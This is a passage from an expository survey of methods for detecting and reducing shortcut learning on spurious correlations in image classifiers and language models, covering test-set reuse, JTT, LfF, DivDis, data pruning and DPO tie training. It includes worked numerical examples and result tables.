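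These models diagnosed poorly, with a median worst-group accuracy of 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues used a score that did not account for the hospital to decide when to stop training, and they acknowledge that using worst-group accuracy instead might have improved the two-hospital models.

### Reusing a test set

A team that runs the removal cycle will test many models, and the best score tends to overstate that model's accuracy. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 80% on the worst group, and the team has 100 test images from that group. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87%, and the team may report a 7-point improvement that doesn't exist.

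Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited each method to 20 evaluations on the test-domain validation data, one per combination of settings. They also mention a technique from privacy research that adds random noise to each accuracy score before the researcher sees it, which makes it harder to tune a model to the quirks of one test set. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warn that the field's standard procedure may still leak information about the test data.

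Suppose the errors on a test set lead the team to a watermark, and the team removes it and tests again. A good score now shows that the watermark no longer causes errors on that kind of data, but the model may still use another shortcut that also works there. Because the team used the test set to choose what to remove, that set has become part of the training process, even if the model never trained on any of its images. New images from the same source would correct a lucky score, but they wouldn't expose a shortcut that works on data from that source.

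Each round of feature removal needs new data from a source that played no part in earlier decisions, such as another hospital. Tracking two features takes four groups of images, so at 1,200 images per group, ten rounds would need 48,000 labelled images from ten different sources.

Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data would avoid the work of labelling a test set, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations. The methods did much better on groups without such correlations. They probably fail because many of them use the model's confidence, and a model that follows a shortcut can be confident when it is wrong.

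### Testing language models

A language model trained on much of the web may have seen a public test set already, so it is hard to know what counts as out-of-distribution. One solution is to plant a spurious pattern in the training data, then test the model on questions where the pattern doesn't hold. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) does this for post-training, the stage that teaches a model which answers people prefer. In one design, the preferred answers contain an irrelevant detail, such as a date, that the rejected answers lack. In another, every correct answer to a maths problem falls between 1 and 5. Because researchers know exactly what they planted, they can accurately measure how much the model relies on it, but naturally occurring patterns may be less obvious.

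Leaving out whole datasets comes closer to ordinary use. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trains malicious-prompt classifiers on all but one of its datasets and tests them on the one left out. The scores of a classifier based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 differed by 8.4 percentage points between this test and the usual one. The study tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting, adversarial training and projecting out the directions that identify a dataset. They changed the held-out score by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

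Projection did the most harm, probably because the directions that identify a dataset overlap with those that identify a malicious prompt. The usual test would not have revealed the problem, because every dataset in it also appears in the training data.

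## Training methods that do not need a list of spurious features

Someone has to identify a spurious feature before it can be removed. Several training methods try to avoid this step. A shortcut can fit the training set as well as the intended rule does, in which case the data alone gives no reason to prefer the intended rule. Some methods therefore add an assumption about how shortcuts behave, and others add information from outside the training set.

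### Two rules and one dataset

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two processes that produce the same data. Suppose a set of coloured digits comes from two sources in equal numbers. The table shows how often shape and colour each match the label under each process.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| World A: colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
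| World B: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| World B: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The core feature is the one whose relationship to the label is the same in both sources, which is shape in world A and colour in world B. But the pooled data look identical in both worlds. Shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of examples, only colour does in 21.25%, only shape does in 11.25%, and neither does in 3.75%. A method that sees only pooled images and labels cannot tell the worlds apart, so any rule it learns will rely on the spurious feature in at least one of them. If it predicts from colour in world A, and colour matches the label in only 10% of new examples, its accuracy will be 10%.

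Lin and colleagues prove that whenever a pooled dataset contains a spurious feature, another process could have produced the same data, with core features that include some that were spurious in the original process.

Knowing which source each example came from resolves the ambiguity. Lin and colleagues tested this on digits, with shape as the core feature in one case and colour in the other. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL, which infers the sources from an early network's errors, scored 67.2% when shape was the core feature and 17.8% when colour was. Invariant risk minimisation, which was given the true sources, scored 66.4% and 84.7% respectively.

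One method uses information that often comes with the data, such as the date or location of each example. A model uses this information to divide the examples into groups, choosing the division that makes the classifier's current rule least stable across them. At the same time, the classifier is trained to find a rule that works in every group. This can succeed only if the spurious correlation varies with the information used.

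The theorem doesn't imply that methods without such information usually fail. An assumption such as "the shortcut is easier to learn" may well be true of most datasets, but a team can't confirm it from the training data alone.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) found that a spurious correlation did harm only when the spurious feature was easier to learn than the task. They trained networks on digits whose colour matched the digit 99% of the time. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on balanced test data, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%. When the spurious feature was easier to learn, networks learned the examples that fit the correlation first and the exceptions later.

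In *Just Train Twice* (JTT), Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use this pattern to find the exceptions. They list the training examples that a briefly trained model gets wrong, then repeat those examples several times when training a second model. On the Waterbirds dataset, the list included 87.5% of the images of waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training set.

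Learning from Failure (LfF) trains its two networks side by side. The first has a loss that exaggerates its early preferences. The second gives each example the weight

L₁/(L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' losses on that example. Suppose the first network gives the right answer a probability of 99% and the second gives it 60%. The weight is then 0.02. If the probabilities are 5% and 40%, as might happen with a waterbird on land, the weight is 0.77.

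The table shows worst-group accuracy in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Of the methods listed, only group DRO used group labels for the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds | Celebrity photographs | Natural language inference | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
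| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. Part of this improvement may come from class balancing, which alone came close to group DRO on the toxic comments.

All methods in the table used group labels in the validation data to choose their settings. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on the celebrity photographs, and LfF's fell to 44.1% and 24.4%. JTT therefore still requires someone to name the spurious feature, but it needs few labels. It reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images.

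The methods also depend on the first model making its mistakes on examples where the shortcut misleads. On UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, JTT reduced the accuracy gap for one and widened it for the other. Mislabelled examples are probably another problem, because even a model that has learned the right rule will disagree with their labels. In the world A test by Lin and colleagues, where a quarter of the labels don't match the digit's shape, LfF scored only 21.2%.

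Updating the list of mistakes too often can lower worst-group accuracy. When Liu and colleagues updated it every 20 epochs (passes through the training data) while training the second model, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 72.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50 epochs.

### Training models that disagree

If every training example follows the shortcut, there are no exceptions to give more weight to. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method, DivDis, for this situation. In its example, all the cows in the training set stand on grass and all the camels on sand, so a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both classify the set perfectly. The team training the model also has unlabelled photographs from the place where it will use the model, some of which show cows on sand.

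DivDis trains one network with several output layers, or heads. Each head must classify the training data correctly, but the heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs should be statistically independent:

minimise Σᵢ loss(head i; training data) + λ Σ I(head i, head j; unlabelled data)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's. Another term discourages a head from giving the same answer to every new photograph. Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't work, because one head could reverse all the other's answers on the new photographs while still using the same feature.

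A person then labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the team keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. A single photograph of a cow on sand can be enough to choose between the animal rule and the background rule. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels. When the shortcut matched every training label, DivDis with four labels did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. On Waterbirds, it improved worst-group accuracy by over 15% when no method could use background labels to choose its settings.

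Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after the other, because training them together was unstable. The second model must fit the training data and also pay a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data:

−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give to "cow". If both are 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second model changes its answer to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20. This method, D-BAT, assumes that at least one rule works on both the training data and the new data.

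Both methods need unlabelled data in which the shortcut and the core feature often conflict. If animal and background are unrelated in the new photographs, the two intended rules have zero mutual information. If they still match 95% of the time, with equal numbers of cows and camels, the mutual information is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1, so DivDis would penalise the pair of rules it is meant to find. Two heads may also be too few. If there are three strong shortcuts, both heads could learn shortcuts, and a few labels would only identify the less harmful one.

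### Deleting the hardest examples

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, take the opposite approach to JTT and delete the examples that a model finds hard. They drew a line through 100 training images, 2% of one class in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and added the same line to test images of another class. The network misclassified nearly all of these test images as the first class when the line had been on the training images that were hardest to recognise, and almost none when it had been on the easiest. The network learned the line early in both cases, but stopped relying on it when the objects in the marked training images were easy to recognise.

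Mulchandani and Kim found a similar pattern in celebrity photographs, where the task was to classify people as male or female. In the training data, 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses significantly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing the easiest 97% did not help. They also reduced the problem without knowing who wore glasses, by removing the hardest photographs in each class.

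The unlabelled version works only for fairly weak shortcuts, which leave the affected examples spread evenly between easy and hard. A strong shortcut makes the examples that follow it easy, so the hardest examples are mostly exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, and deleting them would strengthen the shortcut. So for Waterbirds and natural language inference, Mulchandani and Kim used group labels and removed hard examples only from the groups that followed the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on natural language inference.

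A team that doesn't know which shortcut its model uses can't easily tell whether to repeat the hard examples or delete them. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found that existing algorithms for shrinking datasets can produce highly biased classifiers. The timing of the deletion also matters. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) removed the spurious examples after training and trained the networks for another 70 epochs, but they relied on the shortcut about as much as before.

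Le and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Spuriousity*, prune the network instead of the data. Their method groups training images with similar internal representations, assuming that these clusters partly reflect spurious features. It then looks for a smaller network inside the trained one whose representations place images of the same class from different clusters closer together and images within a cluster farther apart. On the celebrity photographs, the method worked best when it removed 40% to 50% of the network's weights. Accuracy dropped for all groups when it removed more than 70%.

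### Equally good answers in preference data

Language models learn from human preferences by comparing pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs without a separate reward model. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove that DPO generally leaves some weight on spurious features, even with unlimited data and even if people's preferences depend only on the core features. The proof covers models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, and training that changes those scores only slightly. The weights then settle where

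Σθ = (2/β)μ.

Here θ is the change in the weights, μ is the average difference in features between the preferred and rejected answers, Σ contains the average squares and products of those differences, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point.

Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature. The differences in each have an average square of 1, and their average product is 0.8. Preferred answers are ahead by 0.05 on the core feature and 0.045 on the spurious one, and β is 1. The equations are

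- θ_c + 0.8θ_s = 0.10
- 0.8θ_c + θ_s = 0.09

which give a core weight of 0.078 and a spurious weight of 0.028. More pairs from the same source leave these averages unchanged, so they don't reduce the spurious weight. There are exceptions. If preferred answers were ahead by exactly 0.04 on the spurious feature, its weight would be zero, because the feature would then predict preferences only as well as its correlation with the core feature implies. The theorem allows for such cases by saying that the weight is "generically" nonzero.

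The proposed remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features and picks the winner of each pair at random. A model that favours longer answers will be wrong on about half of the ties that differ in length, and a confident error raises the loss more than a confident success lowers it. In the example, if ties make up 30% of the pairs and their spurious differences also have an average square of 1, the spurious weight falls to 0.013 and the core weight rises to 0.090.

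Moya and colleagues also tested tie training in settings the proof does not cover. On artificial data with the spurious correlation reversed, a small neural network was right about 25% of the time, no matter how much ordinary data it was trained on. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, accuracy rose to about 70%. They then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small pretrained language model, to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as the building's age and the size of the lobby were spurious.

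| Training | Correlation intact | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The researchers knew the spurious features in the hotel test and chose ties that differed strongly in them, so it doesn't show that the method works without a list. The theory suggests it could, since ties reduce the weight of any spurious feature that differs between the two answers, even if no one has identified it. Moya and colleagues suggest pairing answers across different prompts to vary many features at once, and say that how to construct ties automatically is an open problem. People also have to recognise when two answers are equally good. If they mistake length for quality, they may accept ties in which the longer answer is worse, and training on these would teach the model to tolerate padding.

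*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, reduces the number of ties needed. It shows that a tie's effect on the model during training is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the scores the model gives to the two answers. A tie with m = 0 has no effect, and one with m = 2 has almost eight times the effect of one with m = 0.2. Choosing the ties with the largest differences reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as choosing at random, with fewer ties. This selection requires no list of spurious features, but the researchers made the candidate ties by changing known ones.

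For reward models, *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* treats length, agreeable tone and sycophancy as one general problem instead of correcting each separately.

### Larger and more varied pretraining

Pretraining on broad data can supply examples that a small training set lacks, such as birds in many places. It accounts for much of the worst-group accuracy that methods reach on Waterbirds. Researchers still kept developing corrections for large pretrained models, including the one in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022).

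Pretraining gives a model more features to use, but later training on biased data can still make it rely on the wrong ones. A classifier built on CLIP still misclassified most images in its worst group on UrbanCars. Llama's results on the hotels show the same problem in a language model.

A larger dataset can contain its own shortcuts, such as the watermarks on photographs of cartons. Pretraining is probably most useful against rare, local shortcuts that the wider data contradict. It protects less against patterns that are common everywhere, such as the tendency for better answers to be longer.

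### What each method needs

The table compares what each method needs in addition to ordinary labelled training data.

| Method | Extra information | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| JTT and LfF | A few group labels to choose settings | The first model's mistakes are mostly exceptions to the shortcut |
| DivDis and D-BAT | Unlabelled data from new conditions, plus a few answers to choose a model | The shortcut and core feature often conflict in the new data |
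| Pruning hard examples | None for weak shortcuts, group labels for strong ones | The team knows which kind it has |
| ZIN | Dates, locations or similar records | The spurious correlation varies with them |
| Tie training | Pairs of equally good answers | The pairs differ in the features that matter |
| Pretraining | A large, varied dataset | That dataset contradicts the shortcut |

DivDis could save the most labelling when a team has data from the place where it will use the model. If each specialist label costs $5, the invented price used earlier, 16 diagnoses would cost $80 and 2,000 shortcut labels would cost $10,000. The $80 is well spent only if one of the heads has learned the right rule. ZIN may need no new labels if a hospital already records the date and scanner for each X-ray.

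JTT still needs human judgement. Labelling 119 validation images takes little work, but someone must already know that the background is the problem. Ties are a good choice when people can judge whether two answers are equally good more easily than they can list everything that might influence a model. If there is only one shortcut and it is easy to delete, like a source tag in the corner of a photograph, naming and removing it takes less work than any of these methods.
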